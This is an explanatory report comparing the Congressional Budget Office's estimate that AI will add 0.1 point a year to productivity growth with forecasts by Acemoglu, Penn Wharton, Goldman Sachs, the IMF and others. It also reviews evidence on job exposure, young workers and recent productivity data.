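# Congressional Budget Office Projections of AI's Economic Effects Compared with Other Forecasts

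## What does the Congressional Budget Office expect AI to do to the economy?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency that provides the US Congress with budget and economic projections. In February 2026 it published its first numerical estimate of AI's effect on the economy. It expects the use of AI to add 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, which would make the American economy about 1 percent larger in 2036 than it would have been without AI. Other forecasters have produced very different estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu puts the gain at less than 0.1 percentage point a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund have also published figures, and some researchers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the research group Epoch AI take seriously the possibility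 that world output could eventually grow by 30 percent a year.

CBO's figure is part of its baseline, which CBO (2026) describes as a projection of the budget and the economy over the next ten years if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. When Congress considers a tax cut, CBO measures the cost against this baseline. CBO assumes unchanged laws by convention, but the economic part of the baseline is a forecast in the ordinary sense. In a shorter outlook published a month earlier, CBO (2026) explained that it aims for "the middle of the range of likely outcomes", so the 0.1 point should be a central estimate rather than a floor or a best case.

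### What the figure measures

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If an accounting firm completes 3 percent more tax returns this year with the same staff, hours and computers, its TFP has risen by 3 percent. Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they estimate how much output growth comes from additional labour and capital and count the rest, including any measurement errors, as TFP growth.

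Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and is what most news reports mean by "productivity". RAND, a research organisation, splits growth in labour productivity into better-quality labour, more capital per worker, and TFP. A firm that buys everyone a second screen can therefore raise its labour productivity without changing its TFP. A gain in TFP usually raises labour productivity by more than the gain itself, because a more efficient firm has reason to buy more equipment. So a forecast of 0.1 point for TFP may be consistent with a forecast of 0.15 point for labour productivity.

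Forecasters also mix growth effects with level effects. A growth effect raises the yearly growth rate, for example from 1.8 to 1.9 percent. A level effect is how much larger output is by a given year than it would otherwise have been. An extra 0.1 percentage point of growth each year for ten years makes output about 1 percent larger. If the extra growth then stops, output stays about 1 percent above its old path, but if it continues, the gap keeps widening. "AI adds 1 percent" could describe either case, or a single year of faster growth.

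CBO projects TFP for the nonfarm business sector, which is about three-quarters of the economy and excludes farms, government, households and most non-profit bodies. CBO (2025) uses TFP in that sector, together with labour and capital, to estimate potential output, the most that the economy can sustainably produce.

### From a list of channels to a number

CBO's first report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* (2024), was requested by the House Budget Committee. It described how AI might affect growth, employment, wages, the distribution of income and the federal budget, but made no forecast. It left open the size, timing and even the direction of the budget effects. According to a summary the committee issued on the day of release, CBO wrote that AI could transform society as the steam engine and electrification had. CBO also listed more modest possible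 effects: better tax audits, fewer improper payments in Medicare and Social Security, and higher federal spending on services that AI had improved.

Fourteen months later, CBO assumed that AI would raise annual total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the nonfarm business sector by 0.1 percentage point over the coming decade (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). In CBO's baseline, this makes output 1 percent higher by 2036 (Bove, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, 2026).

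CBO's stated reason for the 0.1 point is that it expects businesses to adopt "generative AI applications currently in production", which it expects to "improve business efficiency and the organization of work" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the data*). Generative AI produces text, images or computer code on request. CBO closed the forecast on 3 December 2025, so, read literally, the 0.1 point covers only the adoption of tools in use in late 2025 and excludes any gains from better ones.

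That condition seems slightly at odds with the aim of projecting the middle of the likely outcomes. Hardly anyone expects AI products to stay the same for ten years, so an estimate that counts only existing products should fall below the middle unless something else makes up the difference. The underlying trend in CBO's projection of TFP might do so. Any such trend is based on a past full of new technologies, so it could already include part of what future AI contributes. The 0.1 point is much more cautious if the trend leaves out future AI than if it includes some of it, and the published sentence doesn't make clear which CBO had in mind.

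CBO expects business investment to grow by 3.9 percent in 2026. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel 2026) attributes that growth to generative AI and to the investment incentives in the 2025 tax and spending law. Spending on data centres counts towards GDP in the year it happens, whether or not the machines turn out to be useful. It is separate from the 0.1 point, which reflects the benefit of using them.

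CBO has published no estimate of AI's effect after 2036. Its long-term projections cover thirty years and have TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector averaging 1.1 percent a year, but Dynan and colleagues point out that the agency has not publicly quantified its AI assumptions for the later decades. Outsiders cannot tell whether CBO regards AI as a level effect that is complete by 2036 or as a lasting addition to growth.

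In October 2026, Swagel told a conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis that CBO's next economic forecasts, due early in 2027, would incorporate its views on AI, and that future growth would be stronger. He also said CBO had detected an increase in total factor productivity (TFP). *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone can steady the debt* (Ma 2026) gives no figure for either the stronger growth or the TFP increase. The February 2026 baseline remains current until the new forecasts appear.

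### From productivity to GDP

Getting from a gain of 0.1 point in total factor productivity (TFP) growth to 1 percent of GDP takes two steps. The first is to scale the gain by the sector's share of the economy, which is 75 percent. This adds 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 point to annual GDP growth, or about 0.75 percent to GDP over ten years.

The second move brings in investment. When firms become more efficient, each machine earns more, so they buy more machines until the return falls back to roughly where it was. In the textbook growth model output is

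$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where *A* is TFP, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If capital eventually grows in step with output, a rise of *x* percent in *A* raises *Y* by about *x*/(1 − α) percent. With α at about one third, the multiplier is 1.5, and 0.75 percent becomes 1.1 percent. Firms need years to build up the extra capital, so only part of this should arrive within the decade. CBO's 1 percent lies between the two numbers, about where one would expect it.

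Karen Dynan of Harvard, Louise Sheiner of the Brookings Institution, and Douglas Elmendorf of Harvard, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, consider four scenarios. In the first, AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth beyond what CBO already assumes.

| | CBO's AI assumption | First scenario of Dynan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extra TFP growth, nonfarm business sector | 0.1 point a year | 0.5 point a year |
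| Direct addition to GDP growth | 0.075 point a year | 0.38 point a year |
| GDP after ten years, direct effect only | about 0.75% higher | about 3.8% higher |
| GDP after ten years, with extra investment | about 1% higher | about 5% higher |

A fifth of the scenario's 5 percent is 1 percent, which matches CBO's figure. Dynan and colleagues took the response of GDP from an earlier CBO analysis, so the match shows that CBO's two numbers are consistent with each other but isn't independent evidence for either. In the scenario, the growth effect lasts and accumulates, so GDP is 10 percent higher after two decades and 16 percent higher after three.

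AI's contribution of 1 percent of GDP would be worth about $470 billion in 2036. Swagel's tables put federal debt that year at $56.2 trillion, or 120.2 percent of GDP, which implies an economy of about $47 trillion. Swagel's figures also show the potential labour force growing by 0.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2036, down from 0.7 percent between 2008 and 2025. AI adds about 0.1 point a year to GDP growth, including the effect of extra investment, which is enough to offset a third of that decline. Bove reports that CBO called AI an "offsetting factor" to the slowdown in the labour force. Because AI's effect on growth is small, CBO's headline forecast hardly changed when AI entered the baseline. CBO projects real growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, and its growth rates after 2026 are generally the same as those it published in January 2025.

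AI's contribution is also small compared with the uncertainty in CBO's forecast. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP growth (not adjusted for inflation) will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range is 2.4 percentage points wide, about 24 times AI's contribution, so GDP data alone will not show whether CBO was right about AI, even in 2036.

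### What a tenth of a point is worth to the budget

Each 0.1 point of productivity growth, sustained for ten years, changes the cumulative federal deficit by roughly $300 billion, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on CBO's sensitivity estimates. "Productivity" here means total factor productivity (TFP), or at least it did in the workbook CBO published for such estimates in 2018. The AI assumption has therefore reduced projected deficits by about $300 billion. That is a little over 1 percent of the $24.4 trillion total deficit that CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) gives for 2027 to 2036.

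Dynan and colleagues estimate that a larger and longer boost, an extra 0.5 percentage point of total factor productivity growth, would leave federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after thirty years. CBO projects that debt will rise from 101 to 175 percent of GDP over that time, so the boost would offset about half of the increase.

Federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy accounts for 30 of the 39 points. The law ties a new retiree's Social Security benefit to wages, but after that the benefit rises only with prices, so retirees fall behind workers when wages grow quickly. Under CBO's method, the spending that Congress sets each year on areas such as defence, transport and education also shrinks relative to GDP. Another 7 points come from the combined effects of a bigger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt, and revenue relative to GDP accounts for only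 2.

Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this happen. Over past decades, Congress has kept revenue, and spending outside the largest benefit programmes, roughly stable relative to GDP. If it did so again, by cutting taxes or letting programmes grow with national income, much of the saving would disappear, so they call the improvement potentially "at least partly illusory". CBO's assumption about interest rates is also open to question. It expects them to rise by about as much as TFP growth does. If they did not rise at all, debt would be lower by a further 12 percent of GDP.

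### Is the figure too low or too early?

A forecaster can think CBO's 0.1 point is too low without expecting AI to improve. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks labour productivity growth can rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent a year. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports an interview in which Furman said that firms use only a small fraction of what existing models can do. Perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from these models, and he expects the others to follow. His argument directly challenges CBO's estimate because it accepts the "currently in production" condition and still arrives at a much larger number. CBO's 0.1 point of TFP would raise labour productivity growth by about 0.15 point in the long run. However, Furman's forecast covers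 productivity growth from all causes, so the extra point is not an estimate of AI's effect alone.

Elmendorf and the other two economists likewise put all four of their scenarios above CBO's assumption, three by 0.5 point and the fourth by a full point. They call the scenarios illustrations and don't attach probabilities to them. They also say the gain might be small, because public resistance could slow the spread of AI or because AI could replace other sources of progress as those fade. On the second possibility, they cite Charles Jones, who showed that American output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years while one major technology after another arrived. Elmendorf's complaint to The Center Square, a news service, was about Congress. He said he had seen no sign that it was grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

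Jones's observation is probably the best argument for CBO's caution. If electricity and computers mostly kept growth going at its usual pace, a forecaster who adds the full effect of AI to that pace counts some progress twice. This argument relies on precedent, and would fail if AI proved to be a larger change than earlier technologies. Limited adoption also supports CBO's caution. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that use of AI is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. The gains Furman has in mind may well be real but arrive too late to show up fully in a ten-year projection.

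Trump administration officials speak of much faster growth than the 1.8 percent a year that CBO projects. "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the federal debt in September 2026 (quoted in Ma). In May, Kevin Hassett, who leads the White House National Economic Council, had forecast 5 percent growth for 2027. Chinn (2026) observed in *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* that by August, reported GDP was following the average forecast from the *Wall Street Journal*'s April survey of private economists.

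If the labour force grows by 0.4 percent a year, as CBO projects, 3 percent economic growth would require output per worker to grow by about 2.6 percent a year. No period in Swagel's historical table had growth that fast. The highest rate was 2.4 percent, from 1950 to 1973, and the rate during the computer boom of 1991 to 2001 was 2.0 percent. To raise economic growth from 1.8 to 3 percent on its own, AI would have to add 1.2 percentage points a year, twelve times what CBO expects. That is possible, but it would be strange to place it in the middle of the likely outcomes.

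Even 3 percent growth might not affect the debt as much as Bessent hopes. In October 2026, Swagel roughly estimated that stabilising the debt through growth alone would take real growth of 5 to 6 percent. Debt holds steady relative to GDP when nominal growth exceeds the interest rate by the ratio of the primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments) to the debt. CBO puts the 2026 primary deficit at 2.6 percent of GDP and the debt at about 100 percent, so nominal growth must exceed the interest rate by about 2.6 percentage points. Swagel assumed interest rates of 4 to 5 percent, which means nominal growth of around 7 percent, or around 5 percent after inflation. The required growth is lower if interest rates are lower, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model puts it at 3.5 to 4 percent.

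The administration has argued for lower interest rates on the grounds that AI will raise productivity. Lawder and Cowan, reporting for Reuters, noted that CBO's small estimate of those gains undercuts the argument. A large estimate might not have helped much either, because CBO expects faster productivity growth to push interest rates up.

CSIS makes the opposite objection, that CBO should not have counted any gain yet, because the recent rise in labour productivity looks more like firms shedding surplus staff than an effect of AI. It warns that a wrong guess about productivity could add $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years. But that is the cost of assuming that the whole recent acceleration will last, since at $300 billion for each tenth of a point of annual growth, it corresponds to more than 0.7 point. Removing CBO's AI assumption would change the ten-year deficit by about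 $300 billion.

CBO bases its 0.1 point on adoption that has yet to happen, so the absence of AI from the productivity data up to 2025 is only weak evidence against it. The Congressional Research Service, another agency that serves Congress, judges in *Productivity Growth* that AI use at work is probably not yet wide enough to give any immediate boost, but it also finds some evidence that AI raises productivity on particular tasks. For the gain to be zero in 2036, after ten more years of spreading use, those improvements would have to come to nothing or other losses would have to cancel them, which makes zero a fairly bold forecast.

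## How much work could AI affect, and has it changed jobs or productivity yet?

AI raises productivity on particular tasks, so its effect on the whole economy depends partly on how many such tasks there are. Economists call this exposure: the share of tasks or jobs that AI could technically perform or assist, whether or not anyone uses it that way. An exposure study begins with a catalogue of what people in each occupation do. Researchers judge which of those tasks AI could do, work out the exposed share of each occupation, and add up the shares by employment:

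$$E = \sum_i s_i e_i$$

Here *s* is an occupation's share of all workers and *e* is the share of its tasks that AI could do. Suppose half of all workers are clerks, with 40 percent of their tasks exposed, and the other half are roofers, with none. Then 20 percent of all work is exposed, and 50 percent of jobs include some exposed tasks. Both measures are valid, and published studies use each of them.

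### Goldman Sachs's 300 million jobs

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs applied this method to more than 900 US occupations in O\*NET, a database of job tasks. They classed 13 of its 39 types of work activity as open to generative AI and assumed that AI could manage tasks up to level 4 on O\*NET's seven-point difficulty scale. They ruled out occupations that involve a lot of physical or outdoor work.

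On these assumptions, about two-thirds of US occupations are exposed to AI to some degree, and in most of those it could take over between a quarter and a half of the workload. Across the US workforce, that comes to a quarter of all work tasks. The share is 46 percent in office and administrative support, 44 percent in legal work and 6 percent in construction. The global estimate is 18 percent, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

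The total is an "equivalent" because it adds up fractions of jobs. Four people who each have a quarter of their work exposed count as one full-time job, though all four might stay employed. In an illustrative scenario, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would replace workers only in jobs with at least half of their tasks exposed, and would assist workers in jobs with 10 to 49 percent exposed. Under these assumptions, AI would replace 7 percent of US employment, assist 63 percent, and leave 30 percent unaffected.

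GPT-4 had come out the same month, and a limit of level 4 looks low for the AI of late 2026. The bank's scenario with much more powerful AI uses a higher limit, but the exposed share of US work rises only from 25 to 27 percent, presumably because the scenario uses the same list of 13 activities. Adding robots that can do physical work brings the share to 35 percent.

Even a heavily exposed occupation can grow. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) gives the example of cash machines, which spread through American banks in the 1970s and 1980s. Banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who spent less time handing out cash and more time explaining financial services. Teller employment fell later, when banking moved online. New occupations also appear. Goldman Sachs's public summary of its report cites research by the economist David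 Autor showing that 60 percent of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

AI's effect on jobs also depends on which tasks it takes over. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) contrast taxi driving with proofreading. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the streets, so more people could do the job and pay stagnated or fell. Software took over the easy part of proofreading, so the remaining work needed more skill and paid better, but fewer people did it. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases from an exposure score alone.

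### Who gains and who loses in the IMF's studies

The IMF has tried to separate the workers whom AI is likely to help from those it may replace. *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) starts from an existing index of exposure, which measures how far AI applications overlap with the human abilities that an occupation needs. It adds an index of complementarity, which measures how likely AI is to assist people in an occupation rather than replace them. This second index is based on the social, ethical and physical setting of the work and the skill required.

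Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed to AI, since they work mainly with text. But society is unlikely to let AI issue rulings unsupervised, so AI will probably make judges more productive rather than replace them. Clerical workers have much less such protection.

| Share of employment, percent | Exposed, high complementarity | Exposed, low complementarity | All exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
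| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Emerging market economies | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 26 |

Worldwide, about 40 percent of workers are in exposed occupations. In advanced economies, slightly fewer than half of the exposed workers are in occupations that AI is likely to help. The United States is close to the average for these economies, with about 60 percent of workers exposed and roughly half of those in occupations that AI is likely to help. The risk of displacement is similar for low and high earners, but occupations that AI is likely to help are more common among high earners.

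These percentages are not comparable with Goldman's, because Cazzaniga and colleagues count an occupation as exposed if it ranks above the median. The 60 percent is the share of workers in those occupations and doesn't measure how much of their work AI could do. If AI became twice as capable at everything, the ranking and the 60 percent would stay the same. Cazzaniga and colleagues expect the complementarity scores to change as AI makes fewer errors and people become more willing to rely on it. They note that patients in countries with few doctors may welcome an AI consultation sooner than patients elsewhere.

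Later IMF work has begun to examine the effects of AI's spread. In IMF modelling from 2025, AI widens the income gap between countries because rich countries have more exposed work, are better prepared and have better access to data and technology. In *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026) find that vacancies asking for AI skills offer higher wages, but that as these skills spread, employment is lower in exposed occupations with low complementarity, the same occupations the 2024 study identified as at risk.

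The largest recent IMF figure comes from Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*. Using data that the AI company Anthropic publishes on how people use its models, they value the time that AI already saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP, a figure they call indicative. It is not directly comparable with CBO's estimate that AI will make the US economy 1 percent larger by 2036. Fan and Nguyen price the saved hours at what the labour would have cost, but those hours add to output only if people use them for other productive work.

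Barhoumi and colleagues give another reason large savings on some tasks may add little to output. If the remaining tasks are essential and people must still do them, those tasks limit how quickly the work gets finished. A builder who gets drawings in a minute instead of a week still has to wait for the concrete to dry. They therefore expect growth to depend more on how many tasks AI automates than on how well it does each one.

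### Why CBO still expects unemployment to fall

CBO expects the unemployment rate to reach 4.6 percent in 2026, then fall to 4.5 percent in 2027 and 4.2 percent by 2032. It gives a two-thirds chance that the 2026 rate will be between 3.9 and 5.4 percent. This forecast may seem too optimistic, given that 60 percent of American jobs are exposed to AI.

CBO calls 4.2 percent the noncyclical rate of unemployment, which is roughly the rate that remains when the economy is in neither a boom nor a slump. The projected fall to that rate reflects economic recovery rather than a judgment about AI. But the projection implies that people who lose work to AI will mostly find other work or stop looking.

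Exposure figures don't contradict that, because they count tasks that AI could do, not when it will do them or how many people will lose their jobs. If AI replaced the 7 percent of US workers in Goldman's illustration over ten years, that would average 0.7 percent of jobs a year. Cazzaniga and colleagues find that in Britain, 27 percent of workers without a degree and 30 percent of those with one change occupation in an average year. This comparison somewhat overstates how easily displaced workers could find other work, since people tend to move between similar occupations and a displaced clerk gains little by moving to another clerical job. Still, a labour market with that much movement could absorb 0.7 percent a year without much effect on the unemployment rate.

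Unemployment is also a narrow measure of harm, since it excludes a clerk who takes a worse-paid job or retires early. CBO expects the share of people aged 16 and over who work or look for work to fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036, but it attributes the decline to the changing make-up of the population. CBO's projections would be badly wrong if AI displaced people faster than they could find new work for several years running. Barhoumi and colleagues describe such a scenario, in which automation spreads quickly through services and industry and many of the job losses come early. They present it as a case to prepare for, not as a forecast.

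### The productivity data

American labour productivity has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022, up from 1.3 percent between 2013 and 2019. If AI were the cause, the industries most exposed to it should have improved the most. CSIS tested this in July 2026 with six measures of exposure, one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the six predicted which industries cut hours after 2022 or where productivity growth sped up through 2024.

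Many firms hoarded labour in 2020 and 2021, keeping more staff than they needed because they expected demand to return. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus staff, and this relationship held when CSIS included each AI measure in the same regression. A firm that stops keeping surplus staff gets a one-time increase in output per hour.

The economy-wide figures fit this account. Since 2022, output has grown at about the same pace as before, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. CSIS also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that excludes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. It grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026. A single year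 of such data is noisy, though, and the increase in TFP that Swagel mentioned in October suggests the opposite.

The industry test is good evidence that AI did not cause the acceleration up to 2024, but much weaker evidence about 2026. Detailed industry data end in 2024, when the available AI was far less capable. A single industry also includes jobs as different as accountant and driver, so an effect on a few occupations could fail to show up in the industry average. CSIS accepts that the result rules out only effects large enough to change industry-wide figures by 2024.

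Economists at the Federal Reserve Board reached much the same conclusion from a wider review of research and data. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has had little effect on total productivity so far, and attribute the recent pickup mainly to causes that predate generative AI. They find small and mixed effects on the labour market, with some sign of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labour market is yet to come. Their paper appeared in November 2026, but they did most of the analysis in June.

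### Jobs, and young workers in particular

Data on occupations give a finer test than data on industries. *Rethinking Automation Risk*, by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares two sets of occupation scores with employment from 2019 to 2024. The first, based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot, ranks occupations by how well AI suits their work. The highest-ranked occupations gained both jobs and pay. The second comes from a 2017 study by Frey and Osborne, which put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation. Employment did worse in the high-risk occupations than in the low-risk ones, so the ranking was somewhat informative. But the 47 percent figure was a poor guide to job losses, which were far smaller. The pandemic fell within these years and may partly explain the difference between the high-risk and low-risk occupations.

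The evidence of harm is strongest for young workers. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no such decline. The losses were concentrated where AI tends to do the work itself rather than help someone do it.

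A 2026 Brookings research review gives several reasons to doubt that AI has reduced employment in exposed occupations. One team using the government's household survey found that unemployment had risen less in these occupations than elsewhere. Two other teams found that vacancies in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and one of them attributes the fall to rising interest rates. Exposed jobs also tend to differ from others in ways such as how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they exclude technology firms and jobs suited to remote work, which partly addresses these differences but doesn't explain why vacancies fell before ChatGPT's release.

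The measures also give conflicting results. According to Brookings, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure to AI but low on actual use. The IMF considers these workers most at risk, so firms may not have begun using AI for the tasks that exposure scores suggest it could do.

Newer data have strengthened the case that entry-level workers are having more trouble in the job market. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a November study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations are not losing jobs any faster, but they are taking longer to find new ones. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates from the most exposed subjects started out with employment 5 percentage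 points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

By contrast, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was not unusually high for the season. Nor had it risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu chose that summer because they thought it might be the first in which workplaces used enough AI to affect employment. The result did not change when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. Both sets of findings could be true, since graduates in exposed subjects can struggle even if graduates as a group do not.

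Slower hiring would also explain why the damage is hard to see in total employment. A firm that uses AI to avoid recruiting lays nobody off, and the people it doesn't hire are mostly young, a small part of the workforce. AI is probably responsible for some of the slowdown in hiring, but the share is unknown. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports few signs of outright job cuts in the New York Fed's surveys of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey.

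The simplest explanation for the small totals is that firms still make limited use of AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen 2026) reports from Census Bureau data that only about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rebuild around them, but the Congressional Research Service thinks AI could spread faster because much of the work it would change already happens on computers. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, August 2026) reports a survey of US executives that found adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives believed that AI had already made their firms more productive and expected larger gains, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. Those gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less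 from cutting costs.

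## Why do Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and Goldman Sachs reach different growth figures?

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage point a year to American productivity growth over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects about 0.15 point a year to 2035. Goldman Sachs's best-known figure is 1.5 points. Part of the gap arises because Acemoglu and Penn Wharton estimate total factor productivity (TFP), while Goldman estimates labour productivity. Goldman's 1.5 points correspond to about 1 point of TFP, which is still about fifteen times Acemoglu's figure. The rest of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI takes on, how much it saves on that work, how soon firms use it, and what other work people do as a result.

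### The formula most of the forecasters share

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem, the rule that a cost saving in some tasks raises economy-wide TFP by the saving times those tasks' share of output:

$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

If invoicing makes up 2 percent of the economy's costs and software makes it 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer resources. Multiplying the two percentages is exact only for small savings. A large saving reduces invoicing's share of total costs, so each further percentage saved on it frees fewer resources, unless customers respond by buying much more of it.

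Acemoglu starts from an estimate that 19.9 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by value, are exposed to AI. He expects firms to find AI profitable in 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of the economy. In those tasks AI cuts labour costs by 27 percent on average. Labour is only a little over half of the total cost, so the total falls by about 14 percent:

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

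TFP is therefore 0.66 percent higher after ten years, the figure Acemoglu also gave in an article for Fortune (2024). If investment responds as usual, GDP would be about 1 percent higher. The TFP gain is very close to CBO's assumption, which comes to 0.075 percentage point a year when spread over the whole economy.

The first version of Acemoglu's paper put the gain at 0.71 percent because it used a slightly larger cost saving. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), pointed out that this was the total for the decade, not the annual gain. The blogger thought 0.71 point a year would have been plausible.

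Acemoglu suspects that even his own figure is too high. The early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, such as answering routine customer queries, where a system can learn which answers worked. Harder tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for these harder tasks lowered the first version's estimate from 0.71 percent to less than 0.55 percent. In the Fortune article, Acemoglu gives the example of doctors, who could use AI to help with diagnosis but would need much more reliable models than today's.

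### How much work AI takes on

The Penn Wharton study, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), uses Acemoglu's formula but puts the exposed share of the economy at 40 percent instead of 20. Both numbers come from data by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do and scored the groups to make comparisons easier: none (0), up to half (0.25), 50 to 90 percent (0.5), 90 to 99 percent (0.75) and all (1).

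According to Arnon, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages. Acemoglu counted a task only if AI could do more than half of it, so he left out the whole 50 to 90 percent group, whose score is 0.5. He also counted tasks in the 90 to 99 percent group at 75 percent. Arnon uses the midpoints of the original ranges, 70 and 95 percent. This correction seems right because it follows Eloundou and colleagues' definitions, and because Arnon still gets 38 percent when using their scores as weights. On its own, the correction would double Acemoglu's result to about 1.3 percent.

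Exposure does not explain why Goldman's growth figure is the highest. Hatzius and colleagues estimate that 25 percent of US work is exposed to AI, well below Penn Wharton's estimate.

Acemoglu and Arnon both take the 23 percent from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated how often it would pay American firms to replace human visual inspection at current costs. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, object that computer vision may be a poor guide to generative AI, and that using a fixed 23 percent means assuming AI gets no cheaper for ten years. Within a decade, the profitable share would reach about 50 percent if costs fell by 22 percent a year, the recent trend in the price of computing power, and about 80 percent if they halved each year. The 22 percent leaves out any improvement in the models, so 50 percent is not an extreme assumption. The 23 percent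 is probably the weakest number in Acemoglu's calculation.

Aghion and Bunel then run the whole formula again with their own reading of the evidence:

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.57 \approx 0.068$$

Aghion and Bunel's estimate depends on four numbers: the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those tasks that is profitable to automate, the saving in labour costs, and labour's share of costs. They get a productivity gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage point a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The lowest and highest values they consider reasonable give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

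Tripling the exposed share makes the largest difference but is also the least convincing change. The 60 percent comes from an IMF working paper that uses the same kind of index as the IMF study described earlier, so it counts workers in highly exposed occupations rather than exposed work. Aghion and Bunel's formula gives about 0.46 point a year with Arnon's 40 percent and about 0.23 with Acemoglu's 20 percent, which is still three times Acemoglu's result.

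### How much AI saves on each task

Acemoglu's 27 percent saving is the average of two experimental results, a 14 percent gain in customer service and a 40 percent gain in professional writing. He set aside a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56 percent faster, because it tested too narrow a task. Aghion and Bunel include it and use the customer-service gain after several months of practice, about 25 percent, which raises the average to 40 percent. Arnon reviews seven studies and starts from 25 percent, but expects the saving to grow to 40 percent over the coming decades.

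There is a good theoretical reason for forecasts to let the saving from automation grow over time. A firm that switches from a worker to a machine as soon as the two cost the same saves nothing at first. Jones and Tonetti explain that the gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. They find that this gap has historically been at least 5 percentage points a year. At that rate, a task automated at break-even costs about 40 percent less after ten years than it would with a worker. An experiment that measures the saving once, with one model, doesn't capture this growth.

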